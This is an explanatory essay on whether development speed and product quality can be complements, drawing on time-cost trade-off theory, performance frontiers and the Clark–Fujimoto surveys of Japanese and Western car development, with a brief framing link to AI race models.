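# Evidence That Development Speed and Product Quality Can Be Complements, and What It Means for AI Race Models

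## What it means for speed and quality to be complements

Managers judge product development by its speed, its cost and the quality of the product. For most of the twentieth century, they and the economists who studied them assumed that a firm wanting its product sooner had to spend more or accept a worse one. In the 1980s researchers began to describe exceptions. Japanese car makers brought out new models sooner than their Western rivals, with cars of competitive quality, and similar reports followed about factories and then about software teams.

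The same assumption appears in race models of AI development. In these game-theoretic models, developers choose how much safety to adopt while competing to finish first, and the models usually assume that safety slows development. Whether that is right depends partly on what happened in those factories and software teams, and partly on what people mean by saying that speed and quality "go together". The phrase can refer to at least three claims, which need different evidence.

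### Lead time, effort and two kinds of quality

Development speed means a short lead time. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) defines lead time as the calendar time from the start of work on a product concept to its market introduction. Engineering hours, the total time that engineers and technicians spend working on the project, measure effort rather than speed.

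Lead time and total hours don't always move together because some of a project's tasks run in parallel. The critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks that must be done in sequence, sets the lead time. As Clark and colleagues explain, an extra week on a critical task delays the whole project by a week, while an extra week on a task with slack delays nothing until the slack runs out. Since both add to the hours, a firm can finish sooner while using more hours, or save hours without finishing sooner.

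Quality also has two parts. Conformance quality is how free the delivered product is from defects, judged against its own specification. Design quality is how well the product as designed performs and satisfies its users. A car with no faults but a harsh ride has high conformance quality and low design quality. The distinction matters for speed because improving a design usually takes more design work, whereas removing defects takes work now but avoids the work of fixing them later.

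### Why speed should cost something

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, the economist F. M. Scherer (1966) considered a project with many possible technical approaches, each unlikely to work. Suppose there are ten approaches, each of which takes one period, costs one unit of money and has a 20% chance of success. Trying all ten gives an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Running them all at once takes one period and costs ten units. Running them one at a time and stopping at the first success lowers the expected cost to about 4.5 units but may take ten periods.

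Between these extremes, Scherer's formula gives an expected cost of about 5 units for a plan spread evenly over five periods and 6.6 for one spread over two. Shortening the plan from ten periods to five adds half a unit, while shortening it from two to one adds 3.4. The curve is convex, meaning that each further period saved adds more to the cost than the one before.

Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) gives two reasons for that shape besides uncertainty. Adding people speeds a project up, but with diminishing returns. Overlapping two steps also saves time, but engineers then start the later step without all the results of the earlier one.

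The curve's axes are time and money, and it holds quality constant. A manager who wants an earlier date but cannot spend more must lower quality by dropping tests, features or alternative approaches. A hurried manager who can spend more may end up with a better product than a patient one. Ten simultaneous attempts yield two successes on average, and she can pick the better one, whereas the patient manager tries one approach at a time and stops at the first that works. For this reason, Scherer concluded that parallel work becomes more attractive the more a decision-maker values quality above the minimum.

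General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, rejected the curve at a meeting in the early 1960s, insisting that no trade-off existed because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer attributes this to overhead, which makes cost rise with time at the slow end of the curve. In 1961, the economist Richard Nelson gave an illustrative counter-example in which building one prototype of a fighter aircraft had an expected total of $90 million and 58 months. Building two in parallel reduced this to $88 million and 50.8 months, because the second prototype raised the chance of finding a design that was cheap to finish.

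Scherer replied that Nelson had left out the slow alternative. Building at most three prototypes, one after another, and dropping each disappointing one takes 65.7 months on average but costs only $80.4 million. The trade-off between speed and cost returned only once the comparison included a good slow plan. An air force that had been building a single prototype could still have had its aircraft both sooner and for less.

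The usual reference for factories is Wickham Skinner, a Harvard professor who wrote in 1969 that a production system "inevitably involves trade-offs and compromises" (quoted in strategy+business). A machine set up for long, cheap runs of one part is poorly suited to small, urgent orders. *Fifty Years of the Strategic Trade-Offs Model*, a retrospective on Skinner's work, traces his argument to limits he thought inherent in all technology and human organisation. He believed that executives who ignored these limits would end up with less capable systems.

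*New Product Development* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 1996) models quality explicitly. A firm already sells one product and is developing a better one for a market that closes at a fixed date. The new product's performance rises steadily throughout development, the team cannot grow, and each day of development is a day of lost sales. After launch, the firm's market share is Q/(Q + C), where Q is the new product's performance and C is the competition's. Profit peaks at an intermediate launch date, because an earlier launch yields a smaller share and a later one leaves fewer days to sell.

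In their numerical example, the best launch time is about 3.7 when the market lasts 10 units of time, and halving the market's life brings the best launch forward only to about 2.1. They also prove that a firm that minimises break-even time, the point at which revenue has repaid the investment, launches too early to maximise profit. Hewlett-Packard was then trying to halve its break-even times.

Performance in this model means design quality. The model has no defects and no rework, which is work repeated because a team found an error after building on it. More time therefore always produces a better product, and care early on can't save time later. Cohen and colleagues mention that doing design and process work simultaneously can shorten development and make the product easier to manufacture, which might break this pattern. They still treat the stages as sequential because they are interested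 in how long each stage should last. They therefore assume the trade-off between speed and quality and derive how a firm should choose when it faces one.

### Three claims that sound alike

A report that speed and quality go together may describe a correlation across firms, where those with short lead times also tend to have better products. Money alone could produce this correlation, since a rich firm can run all ten of Scherer's approaches at once and keep the best.

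A correlation of this kind does not refute the trade-off either. In a published comment on the work of Clark and colleagues, Scherer re-examined his records on eleven weapons programmes. After allowing for technical difficulty, he found that programmes which slipped further behind schedule also overran their budgets by more, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.67. He still held that the time-cost curve applies when other things are equal, but wrote that those other things undoubtedly affect a project's outcome much more than movement along the curve does. He thought organisation was one of them.

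A different claim is that adopting a particular practice shortens a firm's lead time and makes its products better than they would otherwise have been. This claim is causal, and it is the one a manager would want to act on. It can be true even when speed and quality are not correlated across firms. Cohen and colleagues prove that a firm which becomes quicker at improving performance will always bring out a better product but will not always launch earlier. Within a certain range of ability, its best response is to launch later, because each extra week of development now achieves more. A researcher who compared such firms might find the most capable ones among the slowest and wrongly conclude that their methods had slowed them down.

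The claim that speed and quality are complements can also be meant in the strict sense. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, call activities complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another. If the payoff is a smooth function f(x, y), this means the cross-partial derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is positive, so the benefit of a little more x grows as y grows. The relation is symmetric, so the benefit of a little more y also grows with x.

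Strict complementarity does not determine whether a firm can have more of both. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the firm can by construction get more speed only by giving up some quality, and vice versa, yet the two are strict complements in revenue. Once the new product is out, its revenue is the profit margin times total demand times market share times the remaining selling time. Ten more weeks on the market are therefore worth twice as much to a product with a 40% share as to one with a 20% share. With S for selling time, m for margin times demand, and Q and C as before, revenue is m·S·Q/(Q + C), and its cross-partial derivative with respect to S and Q is m·C/(Q + C)², which is positive.

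Separating the payoff from the feasible choices, as Milgrom and Roberts do, resolves the apparent contradiction. One of their conditions concerns how the payoff responds when both variables rise, and another concerns whether the constraints allow both to rise. Speed and quality can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second.

Practices can be complements too, which makes the causal claim harder to generalize from one firm to another. If practices make each other more effective, a firm that adopts only some of them may do worse than before. Milgrom and Roberts use this to explain why companies outside Japan often had limited success copying single elements of Japanese management, while some that adopted many elements at about the same time did well.

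### The performance frontier

*On theory in operations management* (Schmenner and Swink, 1998) proposed the theory of performance frontiers, which is the usual way to reconcile trade-off theory with the existence of firms that are both fast and good. A performance frontier is the set of best combinations of speed and quality that an organisation can reach with its present methods. On a chart of speed against quality, the frontier slopes downwards, and every combination the organisation could achieve lies on it or below it.

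A firm below its frontier can get faster, better or both by making better use of what it already knows. A firm on the frontier can gain speed only by giving up quality, or the reverse, unless it shifts the frontier outwards with a new method, new equipment or new skill, all of which take money and time to acquire. As a firm approaches its frontier, it runs out of ways to improve one without sacrificing the other, so the trade-off should appear most clearly among the best performers.

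Skinner's trade-offs can therefore be real even if studies of ordinary firms rarely detect them. The evidence roughly fits this. *Impact pathways*, a later article on how firms build operational capabilities, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Rosenzweig and Easton in which trade-offs did not seem to exist. The same article notes that theories in this area have not been robustly confirmed. Confirmation is difficult partly because the frontier is hard to observe. If a firm improves in both speed and quality, one can always say afterwards that it must have been below its frontier or have shifted the frontier. The theory can be tested only when a researcher has independently estimated the firm's distance from the frontier, and few have.

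### A constructed example: checking early or repairing late

A small calculation shows both movements at once. The numbers are invented and come from no real project.

A project needs 40 weeks of building. The team may also spend q weeks on early checking, which catches errors before anyone builds on them. Errors that slip through cause rework late in the project, and this takes 30·exp(−q/5) weeks. The total lead time is

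T = 40 + q + 30·exp(−q/5).

With no checking, the project takes 70 weeks. The first week of checking removes more than five weeks of rework. Later weeks remove less because the easy errors have gone. The team should stop when one more week of checking saves only one week of rework, which happens at q = 5·ln 6, or about 9 weeks. The project then takes about 54 weeks. With 20 weeks of checking, it takes 60.5 weeks.

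A second firm faces the same project but checks better. Its formula has a 3 in place of the 5, so errors disappear faster with each week of checking. Its shortest lead time is 50 weeks, with about 7 weeks of checking.

| Weeks of early checking | First firm: lead time in weeks | First firm: defects left to the late stage | Second firm: lead time in weeks | Second firm: defects left to the late stage |
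|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 100% | 70.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 56.0 | 37% | 50.7 | 19% |
| 7 | 54.4 | 25% | 49.9 | 10% |
| 9 | 54.0 | 17% | 50.5 | 5% |
| 15 | 56.5 | 5% | 55.2 | 1% |
| 20 | 60.5 | 2% | 60.0 | 0.1% |

If late testing misses a fixed share of the defects that reach it, then fewer defects at that stage also mean fewer reach customers, so the percentages can serve as a proxy for conformance quality.

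Considered alone, the first firm is below its frontier between 0 and 9 weeks of checking, and each added week shortens the project and reduces defects. Quality specialists make a similar argument about factories, where preventing a defect can cost less than repairing it. From 9 weeks on, the firm is on its frontier and can reduce defects only by finishing later. The delay is small at first, with a tenth week of checking delaying the project by about half a working day. Reducing defects from 17% to 10% delays it by half a week, and reducing them to 2% delays it by six and a half weeks.

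When each firm works at its own shortest lead time, the second is both faster and better. It finishes in 50 weeks and leaves 10% of defects to the late stage, while the first takes 54 weeks and leaves 17%. The second firm still faces a trade-off, because cutting its share of late defects from 10% to 1% would add about five weeks. Its advantage comes from a frontier that lies further out, and the comparison doesn't show how the first firm could reach that frontier or how much time and money that would take. Skill at checking, for example, might take years to build.

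The second firm also spends less time checking than the first, so a study that counted weeks of checking would find the better performer doing less of it. Skill and checking time are complements in the strict sense only at the start. The first week of checking saves 8.5 weeks of rework at the skilled firm and 5.4 at the other, but the tenth saves only 0.4 weeks at the skilled firm and 0.9 at the other, because the skilled firm has few errors left to find. So better checking can improve both speed and quality while making additional checking less worthwhile.

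An observer could not tell from outcomes alone which situation a slow firm is in. Suppose one firm takes 56 weeks and leaves 37% of its defects to the late stage, while another takes 50 weeks and leaves 10%. The slower firm might be the first firm of the example with only 5 weeks of checking, in which case four more weeks of checking would bring it to 54 weeks and 17%. To close the rest of the gap, it would have to learn to check as the other firm does. A comparison between firms therefore cannot show that any one of them can improve both speed and quality without using more resources. Showing that requires following a single firm as it changes its practices and recording its lead time and defects before and after, along with the resources the change used.

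## Japanese and Western car projects in the 1980s

In 1985 Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto of Harvard began comparing how car makers in Japan, Europe and the United States develop new models. The first results, published with Bruce Chew in 1987, cover 29 projects at 20 companies: eight Japanese, nine European and three American. Each project produced an entirely new model or a major redesign in which more than half the parts were new. The cars went on sale between 1980 and 1987, at prices from $4,300 to more than $40,000.

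Clark and colleagues sent questionnaires to the key people on each project, interviewed them afterwards, and consulted other records when the answers were inconsistent. They assigned each project to the region where the engineers worked, so an Opel car counts as European even though General Motors owned Opel.

| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Average lead time in months (range) | 42.6 (35–51) | 61.9 (50–77) | 62.6 (46–97) |
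| Average engineering hours in millions (range) | 1.16 (0.4–2.0) | 3.48 (1.0–7.0) | 3.64 (0.7–6.5) |
| Average price in 1987 dollars | 9,238 | 13,193 | 19,720 |
| Parts designed new for the car | 82% | 62% | 71% |
| Purchased parts, by value, that suppliers wholly or partly engineered | 70% | 19% | 46% |

The Japanese and American lead times barely overlap. The slowest Japanese project took 51 months and the fastest American one took 50.2. The Japanese projects also used about a third as many hours as the American ones, whereas a simple time-cost curve would suggest that faster development takes more labour. Across all 29 projects, the slower ones tended to use more hours, with a correlation of 0.69 between lead time and hours.

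To illustrate how much speed is worth, Clark and colleagues considered a very successful car that brings in $7.5 billion over five years. Releasing it four months late would lower the present value of its revenue by almost $200 million, and they put the lost profit at nearly $1 million per day of delay.

### Comparing like with like

Part of the gap comes from differences in the cars. Three of the twelve Japanese projects were micro-minis, tiny cars with engines of about 0.55 litres that sold mostly in Japan, while five of the six American projects were medium-sized or large. Leaving out the micro-minis makes little difference, though, adding less than 200,000 hours and one month to the Japanese averages.

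Suppliers matter more. The recorded hours include only the car maker's own staff, and Japanese makers left far more of the engineering to their suppliers. On the other hand, they reused fewer old parts, which gave them more to design. To put the projects on the same footing, Clark and colleagues estimated the share A of a car's total engineering that the project team did itself:

A = 1 − b·[C + S·(1 − C)]

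C is the share of parts that the firm carried over from the previous model or shared with another one, and S is the share of the engineering on new parts that suppliers did. The factor b is the fraction of all engineering that goes into particular parts rather than whole-car work such as styling and road tests. For S, they assumed that suppliers did all the engineering on their standard products, such as batteries and tyres, and 70% on parts for which the car maker specified the performance and the supplier drew up the details. From interviews they set b at 0.9 for Japan, 0.8 for Europe and 0.7 for the United States, though using the same value everywhere made little difference.

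Dividing a project's recorded hours by A gives the hours the firm would have needed to design every part of the car itself. With the average Japanese values, C is 0.18 and S is about 0.51, so A is about 0.46 and the adjusted hours are more than double the recorded hours. With the average American values, A is about 0.67 and the adjusted hours are about half again as high as the recorded hours.

Clark and colleagues made this adjustment for each project. The adjusted averages were 2.70 million hours for Japan, 4.89 million for the United States and 6.43 million for Europe. The adjustment reduced the ratio of American to Japanese hours from 3 to 1.8, and the ratio of European to Japanese hours from 3.1 to 2.4. The absolute gap between American and Japanese hours barely changed, while the gap between European and Japanese hours grew from about 2.5 million to 3.7 million.

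They then used regressions to control for the car's size class, price and number of body types, such as saloon, hatchback and estate. Each extra body type was associated with about a million more hours. With these controls, the difference between the Japanese projects and the rest fell from 3.2 million hours to 2.6 million, with a standard error of 0.8 million. Western makers therefore used about twice as many hours as Japanese makers for a car that was similar on these three measures.

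Clark and colleagues did not need to scale lead time, because calendar time already includes any wait for suppliers. Instead, they added the share of parts that the team designed new and in-house as another control. The Japanese advantage in lead time shrank from 19.9 months to 12.5. Nearly all of the reduction came from the role of suppliers, since controlling for only price and the share of new parts left the advantage at 19.8 months.

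That result is somewhat sensitive to the form of the equation. With price as the only other control, the lead is 13.0 months when the equation multiplies the share of new parts by the share designed in-house, and 17.1 months when it includes the two shares separately. The data aren't enough to determine which form is right, but the Japanese lead is at least a year in every version.

In a later paper, *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development* (1989), Clark and Fujimoto again put the real Japanese advantage at about 12 months. They also split lead time into planning and engineering. Planning took longer when the product was more innovative or the team had more of the car to develop, while engineering time depended on innovation in the production process and on the organisation's capability.

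### How good were the cars?

None of these figures measures quality. Clark and colleagues were still collecting quality data in 1987 and used price as a partial substitute. They reasoned that a car with better performance needs tighter tolerances and more testing, and sells for more.

The researchers considered whether the Japanese makers had saved time by producing worse cars. They rejected this because the trade press, independent tests and sales all suggested that Japanese cars were at least as good as European ones and, if anything, better than American ones. This seems a fair reading of the cars' general reputation in the 1980s, but it doesn't show how good the cars in the sample were.

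The closest thing to a measurement is a set of figures on the start of production at twelve of the companies.

| Average time in months | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start of production to start of sales | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Until quality returned to normal | 1.4 | 11 | 12 |
| Until productivity returned to normal | 4 | 5 | 12 |

The middle row concerns conformance quality. Japanese factories received designs with many fewer faults and were building the new model at their normal quality within weeks, while Western factories took about a year. If "normal" means each factory's own usual level, the figures don't compare the quality of the finished cars, since a factory with low standards would return to them sooner. But they make it unlikely that the Japanese makers had saved time by handing over unfinished designs.

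Design quality is harder to judge, but the same data suggest the old trade-off, because more expensive cars took longer to develop. Before Clark and colleagues adjusted for region, a price difference of $9,500 went with about 5.4 months of extra lead time. European cars in the sample cost over $10,000 more than Japanese ones on average, so price would account for roughly six months of the 20-month gap between the two regions. If price reflects design quality even loosely, the makers of expensive cars were taking longer to achieve it. Japanese makers were faster at any given price, which in frontier theory could mean that their frontier was further out but had the usual slope.

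Price is a poor measure, however, because firms set prices and engineering hours together, which makes price partly a result of the work it is supposed to explain. The economist Clifford Winston raised this objection when Clark and colleagues presented the paper, and Clark agreed that it was a problem.

Clark and Fujimoto's 1991 book, *Product Development Performance*, added an index of total product quality to the comparison. In *Automobiles*, Fujimoto and Takeishi (2001) credited Japan's production and development system with leading in development productivity, design quality and lead time at the same time. They were describing a simplified ideal based on Toyota, so their claim fits the better Japanese makers more closely than it fits the whole industry.

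To win the companies' cooperation, Clark and colleagues let each one pick the project it would discuss, and most picked one they considered a success. This also affects what one can conclude about quality, because the sample shows the companies at their best.

If companies submitted only projects they considered successful, speed and quality could look more opposed in the sample than they are. Suppose a company calls a project successful if it was quick or if the car was excellent. It will submit quick projects with ordinary cars and slow projects with excellent ones, but no slow projects with poor cars. This selection would create a Japanese lead in speed only if companies in different regions defined success differently, with the Japanese choosing their fastest projects and the Europeans their finest cars. The paper does not rule out such a difference.

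### What the discussants doubted

John Meyer, one of the two formal discussants, found the paper's argument plausible but not quite proved. Some of the prices were estimates because the cars had never been sold in the United States, and he would have kept only the cars that had been. He disliked how the hours were scaled, which depends on assumed values such as the 70%. He also noted that the regressions left out the year of introduction. The Japanese cars dated from 1981 to 1985 and the American ones from 1984 to 1987, so if cars were becoming more complex in those years, the comparison favours Japan.

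Scherer, the other discussant, raised a different doubt about the scaling. In 1974 American parts suppliers obtained 4.35 patents per million dollars of research and development, compared with 0.28 for car makers. An hour of a supplier's work may have been worth more than an hour of a car maker's, in which case the adjustment adds too little to the Japanese total. But suppliers may also have been more efficient and needed fewer hours for the same task, in which case it adds too much.

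Meyer found it harder to dismiss the rival explanation that the companies had started from different places. In the early 1970s American makers were building heavy, inefficient cars with rear-wheel drive, while Japanese makers already built the small, economical cars that buyers would soon want. Timothy Bresnahan made the same point in the general discussion. Clark replied that every project in the sample came at least one generation after the company's first major response to higher oil prices. European makers had also built small cars for decades, yet they developed new models as slowly as the Americans did.

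Fujimoto and Takeishi later gave some support to the objection in the case of the United States. American makers had little experience with bodies made as a single steel shell instead of a body bolted to a frame, so their saloons of the early and mid-1980s were of poor quality. Such inexperience could both slow a company's development and make its cars worse. Speed and quality would then be correlated across companies even if neither affected the other.

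Edwin Mansfield, who had compared the time and money Japanese and American firms spent imitating products, warned against applying the result to other industries. He had found a strong Japanese advantage in machinery, electrical equipment and instruments but almost none in chemicals and drugs. The advantage was also greater for modest improvements than for major innovations based on a firm's own new technology. Cars are machines, and new models in the 1980s were mostly modest improvements, so his findings suggest that the Japanese advantage would be strong there.

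Scherer suggested that such large differences in efficiency had lasted because development departments serve their own company, and so face no direct market test, and because engineers with spare time will find things to do, needed or not. He cited a study by Arnold Cooper in which large firms spent three to eight times as much as small ones to develop essentially identical products. Japanese car makers, by contrast, had long been short of engineers. If Scherer was right, many Western makers were well below their performance frontier.

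### The gap after the 1980s

Researchers repeated the survey in the 1990s. Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, found that American and European makers had made significant progress towards Japanese levels. They attributed the improvement to changes in how the makers used suppliers, overlapped phases of development and managed projects.

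The study also covered Korean makers, which were relatively efficient in both lead time and engineering hours but whose cars had lower design quality. Fast development therefore did not automatically bring the high quality seen in Japanese cars. The Korean makers had not necessarily sacrificed quality for speed, though, since they might have built the same cars if they had taken longer.

Nobeoka and Fujimoto's *製品開発の組織能力* ("Organisational capability in product development", 2004) has the longest series. It combines three rounds of the survey and covers 74 projects from 22 companies, for cars that went on sale between 1980 and 1998. The table gives unadjusted averages, with the number of projects in brackets.

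| Cars introduced in | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | 41.0 months, 1.01 million hours (8) | 60.0 months, 4.14 million hours (2) | 61.8 months, 4.27 million hours (5) |
| 1985–89 | 45.8 months, 1.45 million hours (4) | 62.8 months, 3.15 million hours (4) | 59.7 months, 2.71 million hours (6) |
| 1990–94 | 51.0 months, 1.35 million hours (8) | 50.8 months, 2.26 million hours (5) | 58.9 months, 3.48 million hours (10) |
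| 1995–99 | 42.9 months, 0.88 million hours (10) | 57.7 months, 3.12 million hours (5) | 53.8 months, 3.23 million hours (7) |

Nobeoka and Fujimoto then estimated the hours and lead time each project would have needed for a standard compact car with two body types, 70% new parts and 70% of the design work done in-house. By this estimate, Japanese makers needed 1.0 to 1.5 million hours throughout, and Western makers 2.0 to 3.5 million. Adjusted lead times were 45 to 50 months in Japan and more than 55 in the West, except in 1990–94, when American makers were faster than the Japanese. The adjustment for lead time is weak, because the cars' characteristics explained only about 16% of the variation in lead time.

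The American improvement came mainly from shortening the concept phase, which comes before detailed engineering. In engineering, the Japanese lead over the Americans seems to have grown. Nobeoka and Fujimoto regard hours as a better measure of an organisation's capability than project length, because top managers can lengthen a project by deciding slowly or by postponing a launch when money is short.

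By the late 1990s, American engineering hours had risen again. Nobeoka and Fujimoto think that once American makers' profits had recovered, they focused more on cars they could sell at higher prices and less on efficiency. Stricter safety and environmental rules also added work, and the average number of prototypes per project rose from 83 to 188 across the sample. If their explanation is right, American managers still expected design quality to require extra engineering hours, and they were willing to use them.

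The later surveys also provide a check on the role that suppliers seemed to play. Western makers followed the Japanese example and gave their suppliers more of the design work. Between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, the share of design work done in-house fell from 89% to 64% among American makers and from 86% to 55% among European makers, while it rose from 54% to 69% among Japanese makers. Japanese makers were by then doing at least as much of the design in-house as Western makers, yet their lead in hours was as large as ever. Suppliers may have contributed to that lead in the 1980s, but giving them more of the design work was not enough for Western makers to close the gap.

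By the 1990s, many suppliers' engineers worked inside Japanese car makers' offices, more than 1,600 of them at one company. Nobeoka and Fujimoto suspect that the car makers recorded some of these engineers' designs as in-house work. If the car makers did not also count the engineers' hours, the figures overstate the Japanese lead in the late 1990s.

Total lead time in Japan was hardly shorter at the end of the period than at the beginning, but the time from the approval of a car's styling to its launch did shrink. Fujimoto and Takeishi report that it fell from a minimum of about 30 months to 20 or less at some companies. Carmakers wanted to settle the styling as late as possible so that it would reflect customers' latest tastes. Speed in this phase could directly improve design quality, because a company that needs less time to turn a shape into a car can wait longer before choosing the shape.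 None of these papers measured how much better the cars became as a result.

Fujimoto (1996), in *International Comparison of Product Development Performance in the Automotive Industry*, wrote that Japanese makers had kept their lead in individual projects into the 1990s but had relied on it too heavily, which led to "excessive design". Fujimoto and Takeishi list the remedies as fewer variants, more shared parts and simpler designs. The survey data fit this account, with new parts falling from 81% of the average Japanese car in the early 1980s to 61% in the late 1990s. A company that can design parts efficiently is tempted to design too many, and neither lead time nor hours per project measures whether customers needed them.

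### Correlation, cause and complements

The surveys most strongly support a correlation between development speed and product quality at the regional level. In the 1980s, the makers with the shortest lead times also used the fewest hours and had the smoothest starts of production, and their cars had a good reputation. A comparison of regional averages cannot show whether the faster companies within Japan also built the better cars.

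Clark and colleagues did not set out to test strict complementarity. Their illustration of the cost of delay has this property, but only because of the same arithmetic as in Cohen and colleagues' model, so it provides no evidence about car makers in particular.

The evidence for the causal claim is suggestive. When Clark and colleagues added the type of project leadership to their regressions, the unexplained Japanese lead fell to 1.4 million hours and 9.7 months. But only four of the 29 projects had a heavyweight product manager, who had authority over both the concept and the engineering, and most of those four were Japanese. With so few cases, a regression can hardly separate the effect of such a manager from everything else that distinguished Japanese companies. Clark and colleagues thought the whole combination of structure and process made the difference.

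The American carmakers of the early 1990s provide something closer to a before-and-after test, because they changed their practices. Between the late 1980s and 1990–94, their average project became 12 months shorter and took 0.9 million fewer hours. But these averages cover only four and five projects, respectively. Nobeoka and Fujimoto also give no figures for the quality of the cars, so it is unclear whether the same changes made the cars better.

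## How Toyota and its peers found problems early

A car has about 30,000 parts, and engineers must design many of them around one another. Nobeoka and Fujimoto give the example of noise and vibration, which depend on the engine, exhaust, tyres, body, suspension, seats and even the car's outer shape. An engineer who changes one of these can spoil colleagues' work on the others. If they notice the problem while the car exists only on paper, they redraw a part, but once the company has built a prototype and ordered tools, they may have to redo those too.

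In his lecture notes *Development period and Its Reduction*, Fujimoto attributes shorter lead times essentially to finding and solving problems sooner. Front-loading means moving this work to earlier stages of development, when changes are cheap. It could improve both speed and quality, because an error that engineers remove early causes no rework and never reaches a customer.

### Five methods

A heavyweight product manager can settle design disagreements between departments at once, while a weak project leader has to wait for the department heads to do it. This authority also avoids the rework that follows when departments interpret the concept differently, and it protects design quality, because a car can disappoint even if every part meets its own target. Buyers tolerate more noise in a sports car than in a luxury saloon, for example, so someone has to decide what suits each car.

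By 2000 Western companies rated their product managers about as powerful as Japanese companies rated theirs, but Nobeoka and Fujimoto found that the Western managers had less responsibility for the concept and the marketing plan. The researchers attribute this to Western labour markets, where engineering and marketing are separate careers. The companies rated themselves, partly from memory. Japanese companies recalled having heavyweight managers since the early 1980s, whereas Clark and colleagues had counted only four such managers in their whole sample.

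Early supplier engineering also reduces delays from redesigning parts after the first prototype. In the 1980s Western car makers chose the suppliers of many parts only after completing that prototype. A supplier who then found that a part was hard to make or clashed with another could only ask for a redesign. A supplier who joins earlier can prevent both problems. But *Project Scope and Project Performance* (Clark, 1989) points out that handing work to suppliers saves time only if the part is on the critical path and the supplier either works faster than the car maker or allows more parts to proceed in parallel. Extra coordination can cancel the gain.

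Japanese projects also had far fewer people. The table gives Nobeoka and Fujimoto's figures for the late 1990s. Members are people who worked on the project for at least 12 months, and full-time members spent at least 80% of their time on it. The software figures cover only 15 projects.

| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time members | 105 | 424 | 348 |
| Part-time members | 70 | 594 | 232 |
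| Months from first casting of the side-panel die to start of sales | 16–17 | 24 | 24 |
| Final drawings in three dimensions | 49% | 96% | 82% |
| Final drawings detailed enough for a useful digital prototype | 25% | 95% | 69% |

Nobeoka and Fujimoto think Japanese teams were smaller partly because each engineer covered a wider range of tasks. A smaller team spends less time in meetings and waiting for answers. If every full-time member had to coordinate with every other, 105 people would form 5,460 pairs and 424 people would form 89,676, about 16 times as many. Most pairs in a real project never need to talk, but mismatches arise between those that do, when specialists design parts that are each correct on their own but don't work together.

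Toyota fits this picture only partly. *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* (Sobek, Ward and Liker, 1999) reports that the company's engineers rarely moved between functions in their first ten to twenty years. Only the chief engineer and his staff worked on one car at a time. Any breadth the engineers had must have come mostly from wider jobs within their own field.

Building prototypes and dies is manufacturing work within development, so doing it faster shortens development. Dies are the steel tools that press sheet metal into body panels, and those for large panels take so long to make that they often determine the launch date. Japanese makers took seven or eight months less than Western ones to get from the first casting of the side-panel die to the start of sales. Between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, they also moved the start of production engineering from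 27 months before launch to 21.

A slow prototype shop also harms quality, because engineers may change the design before the prototype is ready, and tests on the old version can miss faults in the new one. Japanese projects in the 1980s made dies quickly for complex cars as well as simple ones. Lead times for body dies ranged only from 13 to 16 months, while the cars' prices ranged from $4,000 to $20,000.

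In the mid-1990s Japanese carmakers began to hold joint design reviews before the first prototype. Engineers from design, production and testing went through the drawings together, looking mainly for interference, where two parts occupy the same space. One engineer told Nobeoka and Fujimoto that until the 1980s engineers often found such clashes only in the prototype, but that by the mid-1990s reviews of the drawings caught most of them. Catching a clash in the drawings saves the team from redesigning the parts and fitting new ones to the prototype. The reviews also let production staff object to parts that would be hard to assemble.

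These reviews were difficult because reviewers had to imagine a three-dimensional car from flat drawings, and many production and test staff knew how to inspect a prototype but not a drawing.

### More software, more hours

American projects needed more hours than Japanese ones, even after Nobeoka and Fujimoto adjusted for differences between the cars, although American makers made more use of software that should have solved that problem. Three-dimensional design software lets engineers assemble a digital prototype and look for clashes on a screen. American makers had adopted it several years before the Japanese and used it for nearly all their final drawings, while Japanese makers still drew 59% of chassis and engine parts in two dimensions.

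They therefore credit the organisation rather than the tool. A manager who introduced early reviews at a Japanese company in the early 1990s told them that his team had covered the walls of a room with flat drawings, and that this worked as long as everyone checked them seriously. A digital prototype makes a clash easier to see, but someone from each department still has to look for it, and the departments have to agree on whose part will change. Fujimoto calls it a paradox that the companies that adopted the software late led in shortening development. Stefan Thomke, who worked on the last round of the survey, argues in *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* (2006) that badly integrated tools can even raise costs and reduce performance.

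The comparison shows that software was not enough to close the gap, though the American projects might have taken even longer without it. Among the seven Japanese projects, those with more three-dimensional drawings seemed to need fewer hours. If that pattern is real, software and joint problem-solving may be complements in the strict sense that each makes the other more valuable. Nobeoka and Fujimoto warn that seven projects are too few to confirm the pattern.

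### Front-loading at Toyota

*The effect of "front-loading" problem-solving on product development performance* (Thomke and Fujimoto, 2000) describes how Toyota moved problem-solving to earlier stages of development. A company can do this by passing on lessons from past projects, so that engineers don't have to rediscover the same faults, or by using simulation and other quick tests instead of slow physical prototypes to find new faults sooner.

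Plotted against time, the share of a project's problems that engineers have solved climbs from zero to 100%, and front-loading shifts this curve towards the start of the project. Thomke and Fujimoto conclude that a systematic effort at Toyota shifted problem-solving to earlier stages. The Toyota curves in Fujimoto's lecture notes are labelled "presumption", which suggests that they are estimates rather than complete counts of problems.

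Even with an exact curve, a researcher would need to track each project's launch date and the faults that customers found to connect the shift with speed and quality. A project can launch only once its last serious problem is solved, so solving half the problems three months earlier does not bring the launch forward if a major fault still turns up in the final tests. Early reviews might also record trivial problems that nobody used to write down, which would make the curve rise sooner without improving the car.

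In an earlier paper, *Shortening Product Development Time through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving* (1998), Thomke and Fujimoto suggest that a company can also put the time and money it saves into more innovative products. This would raise design quality, but only if managers chose to spend the savings that way.

### Keeping several designs open

Toyota also made some decisions unusually late, which seems to conflict with front-loading. Most car makers tried to fix specifications early, but Toyota gave its suppliers firm specifications very late, and the suppliers built what seemed an excessive number of prototypes (Ward, Liker and colleagues, 1995, *The Second Toyota Paradox*).

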